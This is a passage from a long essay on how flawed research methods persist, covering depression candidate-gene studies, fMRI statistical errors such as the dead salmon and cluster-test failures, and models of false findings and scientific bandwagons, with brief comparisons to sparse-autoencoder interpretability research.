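In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder tested 18 candidate genes for depression, choosing those that researchers had studied at least ten times in connection with it between 1991 and 2016. The serotonin transporter gene alone appeared in about 38% of the studies. The team registered its main analyses in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, many of them from UK Biobank, a British health study with about half a million volunteers.

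For sixteen of the genes, most researchers had focused on one variant. Border's team tested these variants against eight measures of depression, such as lifetime diagnosis and current severity. It also tested whether the variants interacted with several kinds of adversity, including childhood abuse, adult trauma and living in a poor area. The significance threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003, was lenient because it corrected for the number of variants but not for the many ways of testing each one.

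One variant, in a gene called COMT, passed the threshold. Each copy of one version lowered scores for current depression severity by under 2%. Roughly 8 × 16 tests of this kind would produce about 0.4 false positives on average at that threshold, so a single tiny effect is not much evidence. None of the more than 500 interaction tests passed. As a set, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. One of them, DRD2, was associated with depression in one large sample but not in UK Biobank.

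The team also addressed the complaint that large studies use poor measurements. In simulations, it assigned half of the diagnoses and half of the traumatic experiences by coin toss. Even then, the samples were large enough that they would almost certainly have revealed an effect that a study of 1,000 people has an even chance of detecting. In the real data, the measures did detect an effect of childhood trauma, which raised the odds of a depression diagnosis by about 66%, but the interaction between that trauma and 5-HTTLPR had an odds ratio of 0.99, meaning almost no interaction.

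Border's team concluded that the earlier positive findings for these genes were false and that depression research should abandon them. In Medical Xpress' *Study debunks 'depression genes' hypotheses* (2019), Border advised people to be sceptical of any claim to have found the gene that causes a complex trait. The team also wrote that the genes had been defensible choices given what people knew in the 1990s.

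### What the defenders replied

Supporters of the interaction have mostly argued that researchers measured stress in the wrong way. *5-HTTLPR and use of antidepressants after colorectal cancer* (2015) noted that studies with objective measures of stress and depression seemed to support the interaction most consistently. *Financial difficulties but not other types of recent negative life events* (2016) reported strong interactions with money troubles in particular. Åslund and Nilsson suggested that the short version of 5-HTTLPR makes people more sensitive to good environments as well as bad ones. If so, a study that treats everyone without a major misfortune as unstressed would mix people from happy homes with people from uneventful ones, and could miss the effect.

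*Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, a 2022 meta-analysis with 27,383 participants, gives the most developed version of this argument. It found an odds ratio of 1.43 for chronic stress and 1.01 for acute stress. The argument might be true, and the tests by Border's and Culverhouse's teams did not focus on how long stress lasts. But the meta-analysis pooled published studies, so unpublished failures could have distorted it in the same way as the earlier meta-analyses.

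Replies of this kind could explain why a particular study found nothing, but each also gives researchers another way to look for a positive result. Åslund and Nilsson tested two-, three- and four-way interactions between the gene, good and bad family environments, and sex in samples of 1,457 and 191 adolescents, and reported several. With that many combinations, some will usually be significant by chance. A defender could make a much stronger case by naming one kind of stress in advance and finding the predicted effect in a large new sample.

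A better argument for the method is that it has sometimes worked, but success in one disease was a poor reason to expect success in another. One version of the gene APOE raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease severalfold, and research over several decades has confirmed this. An effect that large shows up in small samples, whereas the effects of common variants on depression are too small for that. Neil Risch, who led the 2009 meta-analysis, said that looking for interactions works best when a single gene has a major effect or the environment has a strong one. APOE was among the 18 genes that Border's team tested, and it had no detectable effect on depression.

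### Genome-wide studies take over

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) doesn't require anyone to guess the right gene. Researchers measure variants across the whole genome and test each of them for an association with the trait. Because so many tests would produce a flood of false positives at the 5% level, they divide 0.05 by roughly the number of independent tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{1{,}000{,}000}=5\times10^{-8}$$

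Researchers then usually check whether any association that passes can be replicated in another sample. They also adjust for ancestry, which candidate gene studies often neglected. If a variant is more common in one population than in another, and the first population is overrepresented among a study's patients, the variant will seem to be associated with the disease even if it has nothing to do with it.

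The method became practical when reading genomes in bulk became cheaper. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium compared about 14,000 patients with seven common diseases against 3,000 shared controls. It was a model for later large collaborations, because no single laboratory could recruit enough people. By 2018, an analysis of 135,458 patients and 344,901 controls had identified 44 regions of the genome linked to depression. *Major Depressive Disorder* (Kamran, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports that the count had reached the hundreds by 2022.

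Genome-wide studies improved because of very large samples and strict thresholds as much as the new technology. Sallis and colleagues point out that the early GWAS of personality were generally small and that most of the associations they reported failed to replicate. For neuroticism, a study of 449,484 people finally found 136 variants. Even the depression results are hard to confirm one at a time. When Border's team looked in UK Biobank for the 16 strongest associations, only three passed, about as many as expected given the low power to detect such small effects.

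Criticism of candidate-gene studies began before there was a better alternative, but it did not make the literature shrink. Critics were arguing in the 1990s that failed replications meant the original reports were flukes, and Hirschhorn's review appeared five years before the Wellcome Trust study. Border's team found no sign that interest in the depression genes had declined by 2016.

The journal *Behavior Genetics* did not adopt a formal policy on these studies until September 2011. Hewitt (2011) justified the policy in *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies* by saying that the literature was full of reports that had not survived rigorous replication. Hewitt cited Duncan and Keller, so their argument influenced at least one editor. An expert panel on genomics also advised NIMH, a major funder, against pursuing the old candidates,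 advice that Border's team cited. By then geneticists had another way to do their work, which made it easier for editors and funders to be strict.

The order of events suggests that most specialists switched because of the better tool. The tool also strengthened the argument against the old method, since Border's team relied on data collected for large-scale genetics. Before such samples existed, defenders could always say that a failed replication was too small or had measured the wrong thing. Still, the new tool and the argument against the old method overlapped for so long that nobody can say how much each contributed, and neither was enough to end candidate gene research.

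### The papers that kept coming

In 2011 Karg's team reported that the 2003 stress paper had over 2,000 citations. Border's team counted over 8,000 by July 2018, nine years after Risch and colleagues reported a null result. The two counts may come from different databases, and some of the later papers cite the finding only to criticise it. But *Candidate Gene–Environment Interaction Research* (2015) still described the literature on such interactions as rapidly expanding, while urging caution about it.

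Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression*, found 141 candidate gene studies of depression published between July 2012 and March 2019, all after the *Behavior Genetics* policy. Of these, 69% did not report a calculation of statistical power. A journal's policy affects only the papers submitted to it, and researchers can publish elsewhere. More than a third of the studies came from China, and the others came from Poland, Korea and about 30 other countries, with only four from the United States. One possible reason is that a small study of a few genes remained affordable for groups outside the big collaborations, though the review didn't examine why researchers chose the method.

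Negative results did not always discourage researchers. A 2021 paper, *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, found no association in patients from north-western Pakistan, and recommended studying the same six genes in more detail. By contrast, Wong, Arathimos and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders and metabolic phenotypes*, tested a new set of candidates about as fairly as possible. Animal research had implicated a brain chemical called relaxin-3 in anxiety and depression. The team tested variants in the related genes on 85,881 to 386,769 people from UK Biobank and found no associations. They also checked three variants that an earlier GWAS had linked to depression and found those associations again, so the null result was not due to a mistake in handling the data. They concluded that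 the method has limits even when the biology behind it is sound.

The debate continued in 2026. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a review published that June, covered studies of whether particular genes change the effect of exercise on depression. It warned that such studies have tended to report implausibly large interactions from modest samples.

In August 2026, Socol, Farcaș and colleagues published *Integrating NRG1 and OXT Polymorphisms, Maternal Psychological Vulnerability, and Obstetric–Neonatal Outcomes*, a pilot study of two candidate genes in pregnancy. They enrolled 82 women at a Romanian hospital and analysed data from 79, of whom 50 had complications such as premature birth. The women gave an extra blood sample at a visit where they also filled in questionnaires about stress and mood, so adding the genetic analysis required little more than laboratory work. None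 of the three variants differed significantly between women with and without complications. The team then combined the variants into a score, using weights it had chosen for biological plausibility, and reported that birth weight and stress differed between women with low, medium and high scores. A formal test of whether the score changed the effect of stress on low birth weight found no evidence that it did.

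Socol and colleagues acknowledged in their introduction the low power, flexible analysis and publication bias of earlier work, as well as the large null test of depression genes. They argued that the genes were still biologically plausible, did no power calculation for the genetic analyses, and called their findings hypothesis-generating. Their claim is much more careful than those in many of the early papers, but the study design has hardly changed.

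Calling a study hypothesis-generating is reasonable if someone later tests the hypotheses. The review by Norkeviciene and colleagues suggests that this seldom happened in depression research. The 141 studies reported significant results for 172 variants, and at least two studies agreed on 13 of them.

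## Neuroimaging: a sequence of corrections, 2006 to 2025

Most geneticists abandoned candidate genes once they had a better method. Researchers who use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which infers brain activity from changes in blood oxygen, faced equally severe criticism but kept using it. The number of papers citing fMRI rose from under 200 in 1995 to over 6,700 in 2015, according to Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump*. The critics had found several mistakes, and researchers could correct most of them without giving up fMRI. But correcting one mistake often left the others in place, and the standard correction for false positives exaggerated results even more.

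### From a scan to a map

An fMRI scan divides the brain into small boxes called voxels. If each is three millimetres across, there are roughly 50,000 of them, according to *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging*. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multiple Testing Error Rates* (2013) describes a typical study, in which a neuroscientist scans a dozen or so people while showing them pictures. For each voxel, the neuroscientist tests whether the signal rises and falls with the pictures. The neuroscientist then publishes a map that shows the voxels that pass a threshold in colour, usually with the rest of the brain blank, and reports that the coloured regions respond to pictures.

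Early studies commonly used a threshold of 0.001, which *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* points out is 50 times stricter than the usual 5%. It is still far too lenient for a whole brain. If no voxel responds to the pictures and the tests are independent, the expected number of false positives is

$$50{,}000\times 0.001=50$$

The chance of getting none at all is 0.999 to the power of 50,000, or about 2 in 10²².

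The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, as in a GWAS, so with 50,000 tests each voxel has to pass a threshold of one in a million. But signals in neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, partly because researchers blur the images slightly before analysing them. The tests are therefore not independent, and the correction misses a lot of real activity. Cluster tests are a popular compromise. The researcher marks every voxel that passes a fairly lenient threshold, then keeps only groups of touching voxels larger than chance should produce.

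### Inferring a state of mind

In 2006, Russell Poldrack criticised reverse inference, the practice of inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region. For example, a study might find that photographs of a politician activate the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and conclude that the politician frightens voters. That conclusion can be wrong even if the activation map is correct because, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* summarises the problem, individual brain systems don't each belong to a single mental function.

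Some invented numbers show how little the amygdala might reveal. Suppose it is active in 60% of experiments that frighten people and 30% of those that don't, and that one experiment in five frightens people. The chance that an experiment with an active amygdala involves fear is then

$$\frac{0.6\times 0.2}{0.6\times 0.2+0.3\times 0.8}\approx 33\%$$

That is higher than 20%, but fear is still the less likely explanation. Scanning more people would only make it more certain that the amygdala was active. The researcher needs to know how often other states of mind activate the same region, or needs separate evidence of fear, such as what the volunteers say they felt.

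### The dead salmon

The most famous criticism of fMRI began as an equipment test. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Craig Bennett and colleagues at Dartmouth College scanned a salmon while developing scanning protocols, after already scanning a pumpkin and a dead bird. In 2008 Bennett went back to the salmon scan for a presentation about false positives.

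In a 2009 conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues described scanning a dead salmon while showing it 15 photographs of people in social situations, for ten seconds each. They asked the fish what emotion each person must have been feeling. At a significance threshold of 0.001, with a minimum cluster size of three voxels, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significant, including a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. Independent tests would have produced about eight false positives. The excess may be partly due to noise that persisted from one moment to the next, which the analysis did not correct for. After either of two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, no voxels were significant, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

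The dead fish was a null control, like a network with random weights, and it showed that the correction worked. Bennett and colleagues argued that most fMRI studies should use such corrections, which the main software packages already offered. Of 241 studies published between 2007 and 2012, 41% did not report a formal correction, according to an earlier count cited in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*.

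Murphy reported in *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* that Bennett's team was apparently having trouble getting the work published, and that some researchers thought corrections for multiple comparisons were too conservative and hid real activity. Missing real activity is a drawback of correction, and Bennett suggested reporting results both with and without it.

Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) complain in *Go Figure* that people, mostly outside the field, cite the poster as proof that fMRI itself is unreliable, and that even neuroimaging researchers frequently misquote it. They partly blame its best-known image, which shows the coloured voxels before correction. The poster gives the corrected result only in words.

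The original data have been lost, so Taylor and colleagues used a scan of another dead salmon, this one shown a flashing checkerboard. They again found false activity before correction and none afterwards. The replication supports the poster's argument, which was about how scans are analyzed, not whether scanners can measure brain activity.

### Selecting and measuring with the same data

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a reported effect more likely to be real, but doesn't ensure that researchers have measured its size properly. In 2009 Edward Vul and colleagues examined many studies that reported extremely high correlations between brain activity and personality. *Replication of Resting State-Task Network Correspondence and Novel Findings* summarises their conclusion that these correlations came from circular analysis, in which researchers searched the brain for voxels that correlated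 strongly with a personality score, then used the same data to report how strong the correlation was.

In a study of 16 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.74 in size to pass a two-sided threshold of 0.001. If the researcher reports the average correlation for the voxels that passed, that average must be at least 0.74, even when the data are pure noise. Correcting for false positives with a stricter threshold of one in a million would remove nearly all of them, but it would make this problem worse, because any voxel that still passed would have a correlation of at least 0.91.

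Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a similar criticism of neuroscience more broadly in the same year and called the practice double dipping. The remedy is to choose the voxels with one part of the data and measure the correlation in another. If the first result was noise, the second will usually be close to zero. This reduces statistical power somewhat, because each step uses only part of the data, but it requires no new technology.

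### Low power

Many fMRI studies had little statistical power. A scan costs about $1,000 an hour, so a laboratory that can afford to scan 25 volunteers may not be able to afford 250. In 2013 Katherine Button and colleagues criticised low power across neuroscience. Small studies miss real effects, and *On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines* explains that they also make a reported finding more likely to be false.

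Low power also makes a larger share of positive results false. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, at the 5% level. The 80 false ones will produce about four false positives whatever the power. With 80% power, the researchers will also find 16 of the 20 real effects, so a fifth of their positive results will be wrong. With 20% power, they will find only four real effects, and half of their positive results will be wrong.

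A small sample is more expensive to fix than a forgotten correction. A laboratory can recruit more people, scan each person for longer, pool its data with other laboratories or study larger effects. Much larger datasets later made it clearer that the best choice depends on the question.

### Cluster tests fail

By 2015 most researchers who corrected for multiple comparisons used cluster tests, and had reason to think they had dealt with the false positives seen in the salmon scan. But hardly anyone had checked whether the tests worked on real scans. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, suggest this was because fMRI data was so expensive to collect. Researchers had mostly used simulated data, which cannot easily reproduce the noise from a living person in a scanner.

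Other laboratories had meanwhile begun to share their scans. Eklund and colleagues downloaded scans of 396 healthy people at rest. They drew two random groups, analyzed the scans as if everyone had been doing a task on a fixed schedule, and compared the groups with standard software. The groups had no real difference, so every significant cluster was a false positive. They repeated this a thousand times for each combination of settings and counted how often at least one significant cluster appeared. This should have happened 5% of the time. When the threshold for forming clusters was 0.01, it happened up to 60% of the time. A threshold of 0.001 gave a much lower rate, though often still above 5%.

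The published version, *Cluster failure* (2016), extended the work to three million analyses. It traced most of the problem to the standard formulas' assumption that the similarity between voxels declines with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans, distant voxels were more alike than this curve implies, so noise produced large clusters more often than the formulas predicted. A lenient threshold made the problem worse because it creates larger clusters.

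A permutation test avoids the assumption. The researcher randomly shuffles the group labels, records the largest cluster, and repeats this many times. If the real grouping produces a larger cluster than 95% of the shuffled ones, the result is significant. This worked well for comparisons between two groups, but it sometimes also produced too many false positives in tests of whether a single group showed activity.

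Many researchers used a rougher rule that accepted any cluster of at least ten touching voxels if each voxel passed a threshold of p < 0.001. Eklund and colleagues found that, with most of the software they tried, this rule produced at least one false cluster in 50–90% of comparisons.

The paper caused a media storm, largely because it said the results called some 40,000 fMRI studies into question. That was roughly the size of the entire literature. Thomas Nichols, one of the paper's authors, regretted the number and worked out a better one, which appears in NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). He used earlier surveys to estimate the share of papers that contained original data (80%), corrected for multiple comparisons (59%), used cluster tests (79%) and chose a threshold of 0.01 or looser (24%):

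$$40{,}000\times0.80\times0.59\times0.79\times0.24\approx 3{,}600$$

The same method gave an estimate of about 13,000 papers that had made no correction at all, so the older mistake was much more common than the new one. Nichols warned against discarding either group of papers outright, since a strong effect would survive a better analysis. The journal at first refused to publish a correction, saying it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed.

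The exaggeration may have helped the paper get noticed. Eklund and colleagues had published similar results years earlier without attracting much attention, according to a later article in Discover, also called *Cluster Failure*. The article attributes the greater attention to a more prestigious journal and the alarming number. Another figure that spread widely, a false positive rate of 70%, came from settings that few studies used. BrainFacts' *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable?* puts the rate for more common tests at 10–20%.

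Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who had devised some of the underlying methods in the 1990s, replied that the tests fail only with a lenient cluster-forming threshold, and that this was already well known (*Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*). Specialists may well have known, but many users evidently didn't, and most seem to have accepted their software's default threshold. In the survey data behind Nichols's estimate, 44 of the 68 studies that used the software package FSL kept its default of 0.01, and 206 of the 298 that used another package, SPM, kept its default of 0.001.

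Other critics objected that the pretend tasks were unrealistic, or that volunteers at rest might all have been doing something similar at the same moments. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) therefore tested a design with two pretend tasks, and another that also gave each person a different schedule. Neither reduced the error rates. The paper also traced the permutation test's failures partly to breathing, heartbeat and other physical noise. Cleaning the scans and testing for both increases and decreases in activity brought that test's error rate down to about 5%.

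### Seventy teams, one dataset

An analyst must make many choices before running any of these tests, such as how much to blur the images and how to allow for head movements. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), by Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and a large collaboration, measured how much these choices affect the results. The organisers gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses about particular brain regions, using its usual methods, and report yes or no for each.

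No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant result. For three others only about 6% did, and for the remaining five between 21% and 37% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. At least four teams found support for each hypothesis, so a researcher who wanted a positive result could have got one with a method that some laboratory uses.

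The collaboration also ran prediction markets, in which researchers bet on the share of teams that would report each result. Those who had not analysed the data expected an average of 69%, and members of the teams expected 60%. The true average was under a third. Working with the data had made researchers better at judging which results more teams would report, but they still greatly overestimated the share.

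The teams' maps agreed more than their answers did. Before thresholding, most of the maps were positively correlated, and combining them produced significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. Taylor and colleagues think people have paid far too little attention to this agreement. In their reading, the teams mostly found the same patterns at different strengths, and thresholding turned small differences in strength into opposite answers. To illustrate how sensitive thresholded results are, they analyzed 47 people from the same dataset, leaving out one person at a time. The number of significant clusters fell by 25% at one step and rose by 18% at another.

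One recommendation is to fade weaker results instead of hiding them. This would help readers compare studies, but it would not have made all 70 teams agree. Some teams' maps showed nearly the reverse of the usual pattern, in several cases because the team had failed to separate the response to winning money from the response to the task as a whole. Readers of an ordinary paper see only one team's analysis and cannot tell whether other teams would have got the same answer.

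### Linking brains to behaviour

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, studied why people differ from one another, for example in intelligence test scores, rather than which brain regions respond to a picture on average. Using three public datasets containing about 50,000 people in all, they correlated features of the brain, such as the thickness of its outer layer or how closely the activity of two regions matched, with measures of ability and mental health.

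Half of the correlations were no larger than 0.01. The strongest 1% started at about 0.06, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than 0.4% of the differences between people. For a single test at the 5% level, the number of people needed for 80% power is roughly

$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.80}{r}\right)^2$$

A study needs about 2,200 people to detect a correlation of 0.06, as Marek and colleagues also found, compared with 31 for a correlation of 0.5. Correcting for all the brain features tested raises the number needed for the smaller correlation to about 9,500. The typical neuroimaging study had about 25 people.

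With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true value is 0.06, any study that finds a significant correlation in the right direction will exaggerate it more than sixfold. Stricter correction for multiple comparisons raises that threshold and increases the exaggeration. The personality studies had the same problem, but splitting the data can't solve it with so few people. Marek and colleagues found that with fewer than 500 people, only about 5% of such associations replicated. Even with nearly 2,000 people in each half of the data, only 25% did.

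These numbers do not apply to all neuroimaging. The same paper notes that 25 people are enough for an accurate average map of how the brain is organised, and that researchers can map one person's brain precisely by scanning it repeatedly. Studies of brain injuries and studies that compare the same people before and after a treatment often have larger effects and need fewer people. *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* (Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues, 2024) also argues that better design can make associations easier to replicate.

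Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that a model combining information from many parts of the brain can do better than a test of one feature at a time. Marek and colleagues had found some support for this. Their best model predicted one kind of intelligence with a correlation of 0.39 in new people, compared with 0.16 for the best single feature. But that model was trained on nearly 2,000 people, and their models' average correlation fell from 0.46 in the original data to 0.17 in new data. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many people a good model needs, and that number probably depends on what the model predicts.

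### Why researchers kept fMRI

Neuroimaging worked for some questions, and its well-replicated maps of how the brain responds to tasks gave researchers a reason to repair their statistics. Candidate gene studies of depression had no comparable success. Even the 70 teams' imaging results became fairly consistent when researchers combined them.

Shared software had helped a bad default spread, but it also made fixes easier to distribute. Three packages accounted for 88% of the 480 studies in the survey of cluster thresholds, so changing a few programs could affect most laboratories. After *Cluster failure*, one of the three, AFNI, added a permutation test and a more realistic noise model, and by 2018 users of all three could run permutation tests.

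Open data let critics test methods without paying for new scans, and let others check their results. Several groups reproduced or extended the cluster results using the same public scans and Eklund and colleagues' code. Large public cohorts let researchers test small associations, as UK Biobank did for depression genes. UK Biobank also provided most of the participants in the study by Marek and colleagues.

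Many of the critics were also insiders. Nichols had spent most of his career comparing statistical methods for brain imaging. He co-wrote *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* (Poldrack, Fletcher et al., 2008), an early checklist for describing methods fully, and later worked on the cluster tests, the study by Marek and colleagues and the paper about the second salmon. In 2016 he told Scientific American that five years earlier people might have dismissed the cluster work as mere troublemaking, but now saw a need to pay attention.

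### What outlasted the critiques

Correction for multiple comparisons became normal. The *Updated Survey* examined studies from 2017 and found that far fewer than the earlier 41% lacked it. But a year after *Cluster failure*, about half of the 2017 studies with cluster tests still used a threshold more lenient than 0.001 or didn't report their threshold. The median sample in the surveyed studies was 33 people, compared with 23 among studies on the data-sharing site OpenNeuro in September 2021.

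Old rules of thumb have also lasted. A 2009 paper by Matthew Lieberman and William Cunningham recommended an uncorrected threshold of 0.005 with a minimum of 10 or 20 voxels, which is looser than the rule that produced false clusters in most of Eklund and colleagues' comparisons. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* found 225 research articles from 2019–2022 that cited the 2009 paper, though some may have cited it for reasons other than its threshold.

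Researchers still usually hide results below the threshold. In 2012, others proposed showing these results faintly, and in 2016 Nichols called for laboratories to publish complete statistical maps, but Taylor and colleagues were still arguing for both in 2025. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025) write in *HCP Multi-Pipeline* that the root causes of disagreement between analyses are an open question. They have released the results of 24 typical analyses of 1,080 people to help others investigate.

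Newer methods have their own problems. In 2018 the Discover article pointed out that analyses of brain networks avoid the flaw in cluster tests but might have undiscovered flaws, and raised the possibility of a 2026 paper called "Network Failure". A later paper, *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics*, reported trouble replicating a link between personality and brain networks. It warned that the way researchers calculate correlations can produce an apparently meaningful network structure even if the brain is not organised that way.

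## How untested methods can spread: models and general studies

Genetics and neuroimaging both produced many findings that later failed. Statisticians, sociologists and philosophers have tried to explain how this can happen in any field, some with formulas or simulations and others by studying scientists at work. They disagree about whether it is a mistake for researchers to crowd into one method. Most of their theories make predictions that someone could check against interpretability research.

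### How many positive findings are true

The best-known formula comes from Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Suppose that researchers test many possible relationships, such as whether particular gene variants are associated with a disease. *R* is the number of real relationships among those tested, divided by the number of unreal ones. A real relationship gives a positive result with a probability equal to the study's power, and an unreal one with a probability of α, the significance threshold. The share of positive results that are true is therefore

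$$\frac{\text{power}\times R}{\text{power}\times R+\alpha}$$

Three cases show how much this share can vary:

| Kind of research | *R* | Power | α | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible hypotheses, small studies | 1/10 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 29% |
| Long shots, small studies | 1/1000 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.4% |
| Long shots, large studies, strict threshold | 1/1000 | 0.8 | 0.00000005 | over 99.9% |

Candidate gene studies resemble the second case if researchers could infer little from biology about which genes matter. Genome-wide studies resemble the third. Most of the difference in the share comes from the strict threshold, since raising the power to 0.8 and leaving α at 0.05 would bring the share to only 1.6%. Large samples are still necessary because few real effects would pass such a threshold in a small study.

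The formula so far assumes that researchers report every result honestly and completely. Ioannidis adds a term for bias, *u*, the share of would-be negative results that are reported as positive because of flexible analysis or selective reporting. In the first case, a *u* of one in ten cuts the share of positive results that are true from 29% to 16%. In the third, a *u* of one in a thousand cuts it from over 99.9% to about 44%, so a strict threshold helps little if researchers can get around it.

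Ioannidis also concluded that findings are less likely to be true in "hotter" fields, where many teams may test the same relationship. If ten teams each test a relationship that isn't real, there is a 40% chance that at least one will get a positive result. In the first case, a relationship that at least one of ten teams has "found" is real only 18% of the time. His conclusion holds if people hear only about the positive results. Someone who saw all ten results would be better informed than someone who saw one. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, stressed how much replication helps. If two independent studies of the first kind both give positive results, the chance that the relationship is real rises from 29% to 62%.

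Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that there were more false claims than many people suspected, but thought the argument that most are false was partly circular, because the model treats even good studies as weak evidence. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations work with any threshold, and that the original examples ranged from 0.1% to 85% true. The formula is simple arithmetic, but the values to put into it are disputed, and nobody can measure *R* directly.

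The model fits exploratory interpretability work poorly. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) explains that it treats each hypothesis as either true or false and assumes that scientists use significance tests. When Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE and looked through its features, they had no fixed list of hypotheses, so *R* had no clear value, and they had no significance threshold to serve as α. The usefulness of SAEs is also a matter of degree and depends on the task. The formula would better suit narrower claims, such as that a certain feature represents a certain word.

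The formula makes a testable prediction that findings should hold up less often where studies are small, hypotheses are unlikely to be true at the outset, and the analysis is flexible. But it takes the hypotheses as given and doesn't explain why so many people choose to work on them.

### Why researchers join a bandwagon

Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, studied how that choice spread through one field. Fujimura defines a scientific bandwagon as a situation in which large numbers of people, laboratories and organisations commit their resources to one approach. In this case, the approach was the oncogene theory, which held that normal genes can turn into genes that cause cancer. Fujimura interviewed scientists, students, administrators and funders, and observed laboratories at work.

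In 1983, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) created a category for oncogene projects, it listed 54, which received $5.5 million. By 1987 it was spending $103.2 million on 648 projects. Because the category was new, some of this growth may be relabelling, but NIH spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research also rose, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987.

Fujimura attributes the growth to a package of theory and standard tools. In the early 1970s only specialists could manipulate DNA, and separating pieces of it by size took "golden hands". By the early 1980s a newcomer could follow a manual and order materials by post, and soon machines did work that had once been enough for a thesis. Many laboratories could use the tools to do experiments, and the theory to choose which genes to study and interpret the results. The theory's supporters also suggested specific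 questions that other cancer researchers could answer with the staff and equipment they had.

Fujimura calls these doable problems. A young scientist needs publishable results before the next grant application or job search, so a problem that takes months is safer than one that might take a decade. One graduate student moved from immunology to oncogenes after a professor said, "There's the funding, go for it." Each person who joined also made joining easier for the next, because suppliers sold more materials, universities created more posts and there were more people to learn from. By 1984, according to Fujimura, researchers were joining mainly because it was a bandwagon. This judgement is based on interviews and would be hard to prove with numbers.

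The theory held up well. Oncogenes do drive many cancers, and doctors now use drugs that block the effects of some of them. A bandwagon is therefore not a sign that a method is bad, but people have many of the same reasons to join whether the method is good or bad.

The rise of SAEs looks similar. Superposition supplied the theory, and laboratories released trained SAEs that anyone could download. Researchers could always study another model or try another SAE variant. If Fujimura's account applies, newcomers should arrive soon after the tools become easy to use, even without new evidence that the method works. Someone could test this by comparing the tools' release dates with the dates of researchers' first SAE papers. The main difficulty is that laboratories usually release tools and promising results together. Fujimura left open whether such packages of theory and tools matter as much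 in other bandwagons.

### How weak methods can win without cheating

A bandwagon can explain why people take up a method, but not why they keep using it badly after critics have pointed out the mistakes. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, suggest that a process like evolution explains this. Laboratories that publish more get more jobs and grants, and their students take their habits to new laboratories. If careless methods produce more papers, they will spread even if everyone is honest and nobody chooses a method in order to publish more.

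Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories. In the main version, each has a power of 0.8 and a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100. More effort prevents false positives but takes time. In each round, a laboratory starts a new study with probability

$$h=1-0.2\log_{10}e$$

One hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory with power *W* reports a false hypothesis as true with probability

$$\alpha=\frac{W}{1+(1-W)\,e}$$

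Journals publish every positive result and no negative ones. Two laboratories, one at the starting effort of 75 and one at 10, would do as follows:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a study in a round | 62% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 27% |
| Share of studies with positive results | 12.5% | 32% |
| Papers per 100 rounds | 7.8 | 25.6 |
| Share of papers that are wrong | 36% | 75% |

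The hasty laboratory publishes over three times as much. At the end of each round, the computer closes the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories. It then chooses ten at random again, and the one with the best publication record starts a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes. Over many rounds, average effort falls towards the minimum, where about 88% of published findings are wrong.

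Replication slowed this decline but did not stop it. Smaldino and McElreath made half of all studies replications and set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times what the original laboratory had gained from the paper. Effort still fell, because some careless laboratories always avoided the penalty, and these published the most.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of the model. Kohrt rewrote the program from the published description and found that the original code mistakenly ignored changes in how often each laboratory chose to replicate earlier work. In the corrected version, laboratories briefly did almost nothing but replications, which were easy to publish even when done carelessly. They later returned to careless new research, so the main conclusion stood. Kohrt and colleagues doubted that an ordinary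 code review would have found the mistake.

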